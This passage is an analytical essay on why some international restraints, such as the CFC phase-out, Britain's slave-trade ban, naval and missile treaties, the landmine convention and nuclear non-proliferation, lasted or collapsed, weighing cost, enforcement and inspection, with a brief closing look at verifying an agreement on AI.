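The protocol had banned almost all production of CFCs worldwide by 2010. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using it to make foam. In 2019 an international team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The team could not locate the rest because there were too few stations elsewhere.

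CFC-11 had become tempting again partly because the protocol also restricted its replacement, HCFC-141b, which became scarcer and more expensive. A substitute keeps the loss from giving up a chemical small only while people can still get the substitute.

Chinese authorities inspected foam factories, shut down illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes a year, back to roughly their earlier level. The other parties imposed no formal penalty on China. Nothing suggests that the Chinese government had approved the production, so this looks more like the failure of control that Chayes and Chayes describe than a deliberate breach. The illegal production took about six years to detect, and the treaty easily survived it.

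HFCs, which replaced many CFCs and HCFCs, don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to cut their use of HFCs by 80–85 per cent over the following three decades. More than 160 parties have ratified it, including China and India. Kigali limits greenhouse gases, as Kyoto did, but the US Senate approved it by 69 to 27 in 2022. Companies were already selling replacements for HFCs, and Kigali, unlike Kyoto, sets limits for developing countries.

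Most of the cuts are still to come. Since 2024 richer countries have had to keep their use 40 per cent below their baseline, while China and most other developing countries have only had to stop theirs from growing. India and several other hot countries don't face a freeze until 2028. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an advocacy group, credits the amendment with avoiding up to 0.5 °C of warming, but that depends on cuts countries haven't yet made.

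### Which came first, the promise or the low cost?

Suppose a country expects to gain 40 by ending the first half of its CFC use and another 40 by ending the second half. Ending the first half would cost it 10 and ending the second would cost 60, so it promises only the first. If making the first cut lowers the cost of the second to 30, the country will promise that too a few years later. Someone who looks only at the final ban will see that the country paid 40 to gain 80, and may conclude that the ban was always cheap.

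Dugoua explains the protocol this way, and the order of events mostly fits. In 1987 the United States proposed a cut of 95 per cent, the European Community wanted only a freeze, and the parties settled on a cut of half. Neither the producers nor the users of CFCs then accepted that a complete phase-out was feasible. DuPont endorsed one in March 1988, and the German producer Hoechst followed that December. In 1989 the European Community and then President Bush backed an end to CFCs by 2000, though Bush added "provided that safe substitutes are available". The parties adopted that deadline in 1990, and in 1992 brought it forward to 1996 for richer countries. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the protocol was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible".

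Falkner objects that this gives governments too much credit, because companies decided which substitutes to develop and how quickly, and governments tightened the treaty after the largest producers had said they could cope. But DuPont had abandoned its research on substitutes in 1981, when it had no assurance of a market for them. Once the treaty provided that assurance, DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

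The science also changed. DuPont announced its support for a phase-out days after a panel set up by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning worldwide. Governments may therefore have accepted a full ban partly because they expected more harm from CFCs, not only because substitutes had become cheaper. Either change lowers net forgone value, but the treaty could have caused only the fall in cost. The clearest example of such a fall is the electronics industry, which went from calling CFC-113 essential to abandoning it within a few years.

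The sceptic is therefore right that the parties gave up little by the time they agreed to end CFCs, but ending them had become cheap partly because of the 1987 agreement. The agreement could have this effect because it began with a cut that governments were willing to promise. European countries could make much of theirs by giving up CFC sprays, as the Americans had done a decade earlier. If the first step had been as difficult as replacing the coolant in every refrigerator, the parties might never have made the promise that led companies to look for substitutes.

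## Have costly restraints ever lasted?

Britain's withdrawal from the slave trade is the best candidate for a counterexample to the sceptic's claim because, unlike the end of CFCs, it stayed expensive for decades.

### Britain and the slave trade

In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves and Britain's West Indian colonies from importing them. Britain had a great deal to lose, since its ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies used slave labour to produce 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Britain never resumed the trade, and it spent sixty years pressing other countries to stop. In 1833 it also passed a law to free the slaves in its own colonies.

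Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, add up several kinds of loss and estimate that these policies cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Yearly average (% of national income) |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
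| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Total as published | 1.78 |

The eight items add up to 1.95, not 1.78. The gap equals the West African item, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out of the total to avoid counting some exports twice.

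The government's own spending, on the navy, diplomacy and compensation, makes up only 0.14 of the 1.78. Most of the rest is business that British merchants, shippers and manufacturers would have done if the country had kept trading in slaves. That part rests on a guess about what would have happened, and it is too high if it ignores what the ships and workers earned elsewhere. Estimates of the sugar economy also differ. Kaufmann and Pape put the value of West Indian sugar production at about 4 per cent of national income in 1805–06, while *The economic case against colonialism*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, puts the income from sugar plantations at no more than 2.5 per cent of the economy at its peak.

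The evidence for the cost to consumers is stronger. From 1835 to 1846, tariffs that favoured sugar from British colonies cost consumers £5–5.5 million a year. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* uses monthly prices and imports from 1840 to 1853 and finds that consumers gained considerably once Parliament opened the market to slave-grown sugar.

Many people in Britain knew at the time that abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. The £20 million that Parliament voted to compensate slave owners was about 5 per cent of GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), and contemporaries expected it to require a 4 per cent tax rise for ten years. But supporters of the 1807 ban didn't foresee its full cost, because they thought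 other countries would soon follow. Britain's persistence after those countries failed to do so is therefore better evidence than the original vote that it was willing to bear the cost. By 1850 its share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 per cent. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign against the trade, mostly from disease.

Britain kept its ban on the slave trade without any foreign government forcing it to. Kaufmann and Pape credit domestic politics, above all the Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. Many Dissenters saw slavery as one part of a wider corruption in English life and believed that God would punish the whole nation for it. For someone who believed this, giving up the slave trade was a net gain, however much the trade earned.

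Most politicians didn't share the Dissenters' fears but needed their votes. Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate after the voting reform of 1832, and the gap between the two main parties was only 4–16 per cent of the vote in elections from 1835 to 1857. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll", in which a party adopts the costly programme of a moral movement to hold power. When the government tried to end the sugar preference in 1841, 33 of its own MPs abandoned it and it fell. Marginal Revolution describes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that ideology was the main influence on how members voted when Parliament considered ending the navy's patrols against slave ships.

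The commitment had limits. Parliament equalised the sugar duties in 1846 after a popular campaign, and demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba jumped. By the late 1840s, traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the record of the 1780s.

Britain had much less success getting other countries to restrain themselves by agreement. The United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had agreed in principle by 1826 to end the slave trade, but a slave ship could escape the British navy by flying the flag of a country that didn't allow searches. At their peak, around 1850, the patrols took up over 14 per cent of the British fleet. They freed some 150,000 people over the campaign, while traders shipped an average of 525,000 per decade between 1811 and 1850. Gwee and Tan conclude that the patrols reduced the trade only modestly, and that the large fall came when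 Brazil, the biggest remaining market, banned slave imports in 1850. Brazil acted after British warships had entered its harbours and burned slave ships.

Britain was more careful with stronger countries. In 1845 it agreed to suspend a search treaty with France because the French were angry about the seizure of their ships. In 1858 it began searching ships in Cuban waters, then withdrew when the United States reacted harshly.

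Britain's ban on its own slave trade disproves the claim that every lasting restraint was cheap. Even a third of the cost Kaufmann and Pape estimate would be about 0.6 per cent of national income a year, more than twice the share that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. But Kaufmann and Pape regard it as the only clear case of a state paying so much for a moral cause abroad. Britain was also unusually safe. It had destroyed the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805, so it could let rivals take over a profitable trade without much fear that they would use the profits to defeat it.

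### Technologies that countries did without

Domestic opposition has also kept countries from using technologies that no treaty forbids. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates, in three case studies, what societies lost by holding back nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers.

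Safety rules made nuclear power much more expensive in the United States. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger estimates that under different rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving 20 per cent of that from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution and $30 billion in climate damage each year.

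The result depends heavily on comparing nuclear power with coal. Natural gas costs about as much as nuclear power would under the better rules, so replacing gas would save almost nothing on electricity. It would still prevent about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion in climate damage, but most of the climate benefit would go to other countries.

Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths each year. Germany gained about $0.2 billion a year from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents. Leaving aside the deaths, the net loss was under 0.1 per cent of national income, a small fraction of what Kaufmann and Pape estimate Britain paid.

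Italy's restraint has lasted longer. It closed its last reactors by 1990, after a referendum prompted by the Chernobyl disaster. A later government that favoured nuclear power put the cost of this decision at over €50 billion, but 94 per cent of voters rejected its plan for new reactors in 2011. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy and Germany could give up nuclear power while France kept it because French reactors don't threaten them and they can buy French electricity.

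Geoengineering has the largest global benefits of the three, but a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year from it, by AI Impacts' estimate. Scientists did much of the restraining, publishing only one or two papers a year on the subject until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers have tried twice since 2010 to run outdoor experiments, and opponents helped stop both.

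Restraint on geoengineering has already slipped a little. In April 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. The restraint has also cost little so far, because most of the estimated benefit of geoengineering would come around the middle of the century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, isn't surprised that nobody has deployed it while the damage from warming is still fairly low.

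The figures for challenge trials are the most striking. These trials deliberately infect volunteers, so they don't have to wait, as ordinary vaccine trials do, for enough participants to catch the disease naturally. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have delivered COVID-19 vaccines two months sooner. By one estimate, the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months, so ending it two months earlier would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion.

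That calculation assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020, although these usually take at least a year, and that approving vaccines two months sooner would have shortened the pandemic by two months. Comparing deaths before and after vaccines became common gives an estimate of about 20,000 American lives saved, instead of 90,000–110,000. Some experts doubt that challenge trials would have helped much. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, Kirsten Lyke of the University of Maryland points out that the disease was common enough for ordinary trials with 30,000–40,000 participants per vaccine.

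It is also unclear who gave up this value. Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by launching a vaccine two months earlier, but they needed approval from regulators and ethics boards. Those bodies expect blame if a volunteer dies and little credit if a vaccine arrives early. The public bore most of the loss but didn't make the decision. Korzekwa considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects the value of AI to be easier for developers to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering.

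The cases are better evidence that social norms can enforce restraint. Korzekwa imagines Pfizer infecting volunteers in defiance of regulators, and expects that it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived as a company. A penalty that severe can deter a firm from even a very profitable step. But it depends on regulators, doctors and customers all disapproving, and governments competing for power seldom face such united disapproval.

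Maas's survey of delayed and abandoned technologies lists about 160 candidate cases, but they can't all count as costly restraints, and Maas warns that many need much more investigation. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas writes that some projects ended because people thought they wouldn't work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. Others ended because of political infighting. Only a few seem to have ended because of a treaty, public pressure, or concern about risk or international standing. Militaries had little use for one entry, the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Another entry, the control of firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, lasted some 250 years, according to the essay. Japan was mostly at peace in that period and had little contact with foreign rivals.

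The list may also be too short, since abandoned projects often leave few records. But until someone estimates how much people gave up in each case, the list's length is only weak evidence of how often they give up something valuable.

Heninger argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading, because copying is easier than inventing. By that reasoning, nuclear weapons should have been especially hard to keep from spreading, because everyone knew after 1945 that they worked.

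### Countries that could have built the bomb

About thirty states have at least considered acquiring nuclear weapons, and most of them don't have any. West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Sweden each had the industry and scientists to build nuclear weapons, or could have acquired both within some years. All four joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits them not to do so, and have stayed in it for about half a century.

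Nobody can reliably measure what these four countries gave up by not building nuclear weapons. Their own weapons would have let them deter an attack without relying on anyone else, which mattered to countries that faced the Soviet Union or North Korea. But three of them, West Germany, Japan and South Korea, had a good substitute in the United States' promise to defend them, if necessary with its own nuclear weapons.

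In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) argues that allies judge the American promise to protect them mainly by the US troops stationed near them. When they expect Washington to withdraw many of those troops, they begin to doubt the promise and take more interest in acquiring nuclear weapons. South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers. In 1977, when President Carter planned to bring home the remaining ground forces, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States extend its "nuclear umbrella" to South Korea. The ambassador was baffled, because the umbrella already covered the country. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal plan.

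The United States also used pressure, pushing South Korea between 1974 and 1976 to stop its weapons programme and ratify the treaty. This only partly worked, since South Korea kept breaking nuclear inspection rules into the early 1980s, though it never built a bomb.

Scholars disagree about which kind of pressure keeps allies from building nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studies West Germany from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that a protector may have to threaten to abandon its ally as well as promise to defend it. Lanoszka finds this puzzling, because fear of abandonment is what makes allies want a bomb. Lanoszka argues that the United States has more leverage when an ally depends on it for trade and technology, and that it deserves less credit for allies' nuclear restraint than many scholars give it.

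US protection reduced what allies gave up by not having nuclear weapons, and US threats gave them more to lose by building them. The United States took on part of the burden itself by stationing troops abroad and accepting the risk of being drawn into a nuclear war. Similarly, richer countries helped pay for developing countries to phase out CFCs through the Multilateral Fund.

West Germany and Japan also gave up less than a complete ban would have required, because both acquired the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. These are the hardest steps towards a bomb, so both countries kept the option of building one later. South Korea, by contrast, had to accept a ban on reprocessing.

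Sweden comes closer to a counterexample because it had no alliance. It began research on nuclear weapons in 1945, and in the 1950s its military leaders wanted about a hundred for use against an invasion. The government kept putting off the decision and signed the treaty in 1968. Many members of the governing Social Democratic party opposed the bomb on principle, and parts of the armed forces came to fear that it would use up the money for aircraft and ships. Swedish leaders also had reason to hope that NATO would resist a Soviet attack on Sweden, although it had no treaty obligation to do so. Sweden gave up a weapon its generals had asked for, but its government had come to doubt that the weapon was worth building.

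American protection no longer looks as dependable as it did. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, examines why Germans are again debating whether to build their own nuclear weapons, and lists the strength of the American commitment and the threat from Russia among the conditions that matter. South Koreans are having a similar debate. If the American commitment to defend these countries weakens, they give up more each year by not building nuclear weapons, even though the treaty hasn't changed.

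### A treaty between naval rivals

Britain acted alone against slavery, and the countries that gave up nuclear weapons were mostly under the protection of a stronger country. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, limited battleships, the most important weapon of the day, among the strongest naval powers. Control of the sea depended on battleships, and the United States, Britain and Japan were all building larger ones.

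The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Naval Conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 large warships. The United States had already spent over $330 million on the 15 that were still under construction. He asked Britain and Japan to scrap 36 between them. The final treaty was close to this proposal. It also stopped almost all battleship construction for ten years and fixed the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. France and Italy accepted lower limits.

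The Washington treaty was very deep by the measure that Downs and colleagues suggest, because the parties destroyed ships they already had and cancelled others that were half built.

It is less clear that the parties expected to be worse off. Battleships are useful mainly against other battleships, so navies that made cuts together lost little strength relative to one another. They also saved a lot of money. Japan was spending nearly a third of its government budget on the navy in 1921, and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships that Hughes offered to scrap. In return for Japan's smaller fleet, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The treaty's main burden was therefore the temptation to defect, since any party could have gained a great deal by secretly building a larger fleet.

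The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took about three years to build and was very hard to hide in a shipyard, so rivals would have had time to respond to cheating. Excess weight was harder to detect. The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller type of warship, to 10,000 tons, and Japan and Italy built several that exceeded the limit by 10 per cent or more. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and the British discovered that it was much heavier than Italy had declared.

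The parties also competed in the kinds of ship whose numbers the treaty did not limit. They built more cruisers until a second treaty restricted those too in 1930.

Japan's leaders increasingly wanted a larger fleet as their ambitions in China grew, and many naval officers had always resented the lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936, after less than fifteen years. Japan then began building the two largest battleships in history, each nearly twice the treaty's weight limit.

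The naval treaty shows that rivals of roughly equal strength can agree to deep cuts. But its members had no protector to compensate them when the terms became less attractive, and none of them could force another to stay. Britain's ban on its own slave trade had survived other countries' refusal to join, because the voters who wanted the ban cared about what Britain did. A navy, however, had no reason to limit its battleships unless its rivals did the same. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired.

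## Is low cost the real cause, or something that goes with it?

Treaties differ in many ways, so comparing those that lasted with those that didn't can't easily isolate the effect of cost. A better test is a treaty whose terms stayed the same while the forbidden activity became more valuable to some of its parties. If the value of what states give up decides whether they keep a promise, those parties should be the ones that leave.

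### The landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or touches them. Mines designed to destroy vehicles remain legal. The convention had 166 parties before the recent departures (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Russia, China and the United States never joined.

Five countries left between December 2025 and February 2026, each after the required six months' notice. Delval and Rogers (2026) trace their decisions in *Legality and Reality*, and the mine-clearance charity MAG gives the departure dates.

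| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Four of the five governments cited a growing military threat to NATO members next to Russia and Belarus (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). The war in Ukraine had also shown that mines still work. Russia built a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, with dense minefields, and Delval and Rogers think it played a significant role in blunting Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Mines slow attackers down and steer them towards places where artillery and drones can hit them.

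Finland's armed forces concluded that mines would delay an invader, reduce Finnish casualties and be simple for conscripts to use, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns*. Finland had destroyed over a million mines by August 2015 to comply with the convention (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Finland*). Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to make new mines.

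Eight of the 166 parties had a land border with Russia, and five of them left the convention. Ukraine, which was already using the mines against Russian forces, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. Norway and Belarus stayed, as did the other 158 parties. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 162 countries are still bound, which is the 166 minus the five that left, plus Lebanon, which has since joined.

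The two neighbours that stayed also had less to gain from mines. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, while Finland's is about 1,340. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Fouche of Reuters that his country had bought "extremely advanced systems" and wasn't worried about its defence. He also wanted to preserve the stigma against mines, so having other weapons was only part of Norway's reason for staying. Belarus is Russia's ally and doesn't need mines to keep Russia out. Ivanova (2026) notes that Belarus has never signalled any intention to leave the treaty.

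The five countries left the treaty because they came to think an invasion was more likely and that mines would be more useful if one came. A collapse of trust between the parties doesn't explain the departures, because the five had always known that Russia was free to keep its mines. Hostility mattered because it made the forbidden weapon more valuable to them.

A government could leave the mine ban convention without expecting mines to be very useful. On the day of the joint statement, Estonia's defence minister said his country had "no plans to develop, stockpile, or use" mines (Euronews, 2025). But a country at war can't complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so a government that thinks it might want mines during an invasion has to leave in peacetime. Ukraine hadn't left before it was at war, and in December 2025 the other parties declared that the convention doesn't allow a country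 to suspend its obligations instead.

Leaving also had few consequences. The convention provides no penalty for withdrawal. The remaining parties expressed "regret", and New Zealand, speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this was too weak. So a modest rise in the value of mines was enough to outweigh what the departing governments expected to lose by leaving.

Lebanon doesn't fit this pattern. It joined while facing an invasion, which Norwegian People's Aid presents in *Lebanon joins the Mine Ban Treaty amid war and invasion* as proof that the norm is still strong. But mines left from earlier wars have harmed Lebanese people for decades. The government may expect that any mines it laid would mostly hurt its own population, so it would forgo little net value by giving them up, even in wartime.

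### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It barred both from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles and limited each to a few interceptors at fixed sites. At the time, both seemed to lose little by giving up these defences, because they couldn't stop a large attack and the other side could offset any improvement by building more missiles. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports that by the late 1960s experts and the public widely condemned missile defences, arguing that they made nuclear war more likely.

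The treaty survived one rise in the expected value of missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles, partly from space, and the United States spent $14.7 billion on it from 1985 to 1989. The administration stayed in the treaty but claimed the treaty allowed tests of defences based on "other physical principles". Soviet negotiators had insisted on that wording in 1972 to protect a Soviet laser project, which later failed. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* explains that the Americans were in no hurry to withdraw while the results were uncertain, especially since limits on Soviet missiles were tied to the treaty. A Senate committee rejected the administration's reading, the technology disappointed, and funding fell.

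President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended six months later. By then, American officials wanted protection against a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea, a much easier task than stopping thousands of Soviet ones. Russia was also much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so the United States had less reason to fear its response. Russia did abandon START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads, but that treaty had never taken effect.

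The value of the forbidden weapon had risen and the expected punishment had fallen, so we can't tell from the American withdrawal which mattered more. The officials who left the treaty expected more than the United States went on to build, which was only two bases for defence against long-range missiles over the next twenty years. Someone judging in hindsight by those bases alone could underestimate how much the treaty seemed to restrict the country in 2001.

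### Cheap promises that broke

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germ weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union also had a nuclear arsenal, so it seemed to be giving up just as little.

The Soviet Union instead expanded its programme. Around the time it joined the convention, it set up Biopreparat, which developed weapons under cover of civilian research and drug production. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before President Yeltsin admitted that the programme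 had existed.

Spending on this scale suggests that Soviet leaders valued the weapons much more than Nixon's advisers did. But it would be circular to conclude that keeping the promise required a large sacrifice just because the Soviets broke it. It may have required little sacrifice even though the temptation to defect was large, since the United States had given up its own germ weapons.

The convention also gave Soviet leaders little reason to fear the consequences of cheating. It had no inspectors, and the United States had disarmed before it could be sure of anything in return. In terms of the repeated game, the collapse of the agreement (P) would have left Soviet leaders little worse off than mutual restraint (R), which makes even a promise that is easy to keep fragile. Some people who worked in the Soviet programme later said they had believed the United States was secretly doing the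 same. If their leaders believed it too, inspections of American laboratories might have removed one reason to cheat.

Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission is harder to explain by what Japan stood to gain. The commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan objected at first but dropped its objection when the United States threatened Japanese fishing rights in American waters. It then killed hundreds of whales a year in the Antarctic under an exemption for scientific research, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify for the exemption.

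In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, by 41 votes to 27. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. The industry employed about 300 people. The Japanese were eating a few thousand tonnes of whale meat a year, compared with more than 200,000 tonnes in the early 1960s. Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, because it could no longer use the research exemption there, which further reduced what it gained by leaving.

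In Japan, politicians from whaling towns had influence in the governing party, and officials treated whaling as part of the country's right to use the sea. The value a country gives up under an agreement could include this kind of national pride, as it did for Argentina's and Chile's claims in Antarctica. But pride is hard to measure except by what a government does to satisfy it, so using pride to explain what the government does is circular.

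The lack of enforcement is a simpler explanation. The American threat had worked in the 1980s because Japan's fleet wanted access to American waters, but the United States then closed those waters to foreign fleets and had nothing left to take away. Other whaling countries also had no plans to retaliate by hunting more whales if Japan left. A country that gives up little by keeping a promise can still break it for a small reason if it would lose even less by doing so.

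### Inspectors who learn too much

Secrecy could explain which agreements exist better than cost does. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other watches. Without a deal, they waste money on arms or end up at war. With one, the first state refrains and receives better terms in return. The deal can deter cheating if

d × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ d × λ × G − k.

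The right-hand side is a cheat's expected gain. Arming costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ, and G is how much better off the cheat is after succeeding than after being caught and punished. The left-hand side is the cheat's expected loss. S is the two states' total gain from the deal, and the term in square brackets is the chance that the cheating is revealed, either because it succeeds or because the other state detects it first, with probability τ. As before, d is the discount factor.

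A larger G requires a larger τ, which fits the theory that costly promises need better detection. But states can raise τ by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was cheating, some level of access would make a deal possible however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, a rival would immediately see a state start to arm and respond. The state would then be in the same position as if there had never been a deal, so neither side would lose anything by trying one.

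Inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. If the access needed to reassure one side would leave the other too exposed, the two sides can't make a deal, even when both would gain from it.

Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war fits this account. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein had good reason to resist even with no weapons to hide, because the inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the security office that protected him while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

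The same problem helps explain why the naval powers limited battleships in the 1920s but not armies or aircraft. Battleships were hard to hide, but inspectors checking on aircraft would have had to visit factories that also made civilian planes. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, a state one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

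Secrecy also prevented a full ban on nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so checking a full ban would have required inspectors on the ground, who might spy. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

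Better procedures can sometimes limit the secrets that inspections reveal. In the early 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. In the second round it proposed inspecting a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

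These cases are good evidence that the need for secrecy prevents agreements, but weaker evidence about why existing agreements last. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, three decades after the two sides had agreed on how to inspect it. The ABM Treaty ended even though each side could check compliance with its own satellites. The five countries that left the landmine ban didn't leave to avoid inspections.

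The model also assumes that arms are worth having only because they give one state power over another, so if both sides hold back, they avoid the expense and lose nothing. That assumption doesn't hold for krill, whales or oil, which are valuable even to a country without rivals. Even perfect inspection can't produce a deal if the parties would rather exploit the resource than limit its use.

For weapons, the cost of restraint affects how much secrecy an agreement can tolerate. When a forbidden weapon is worth little, G is small and a low chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, so states can rely on their own satellites and spies, as they did for the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Low cost may therefore have helped some agreements survive mainly because the parties didn't have to agree on inspections.

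Daley thinks an agreement on AI would face the same difficulty. A large cluster of AI chips is easy to find because it uses so much power, but the same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Better technology won't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that tools that reveal cheating can also give away military secrets, and Daley adds that improved analysis could extract more from the data a country hands over.

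### Military value and horror

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, treat a weapon's military value as central but not decisive. In their account, states weigh that value against the weapon's "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to political or military stability. Even when states want restraint, it must also be feasible. The rules have to be clear, states have to be able to follow them and verify one another's compliance, and the number of countries whose cooperation is essential should be small.

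A weapon's horribleness is different from the harm subtracted in calculating net forgone value. A government may dislike a weapon for what it does to foreign soldiers or civilians, even if it expects no harm to its own country. This helps explain why countries far from any minefield joined the Ottawa Convention.

The departures from the mine ban convention suggest that military value can outweigh horror at a weapon. The five governments left because mines had become more useful to them, although mines were as cruel in 2025 as when Finland joined in 2012. Civilians made up about 84 per cent of the 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, according to ABC News. The governments promised to keep protecting civilians under other laws of war.

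Scharre and Lamberth also review earlier lists of criteria by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor in whether states can restrain it. Their agreement supports the sceptic less than it might appear to, because arms control scholars study many of the same famous treaties.

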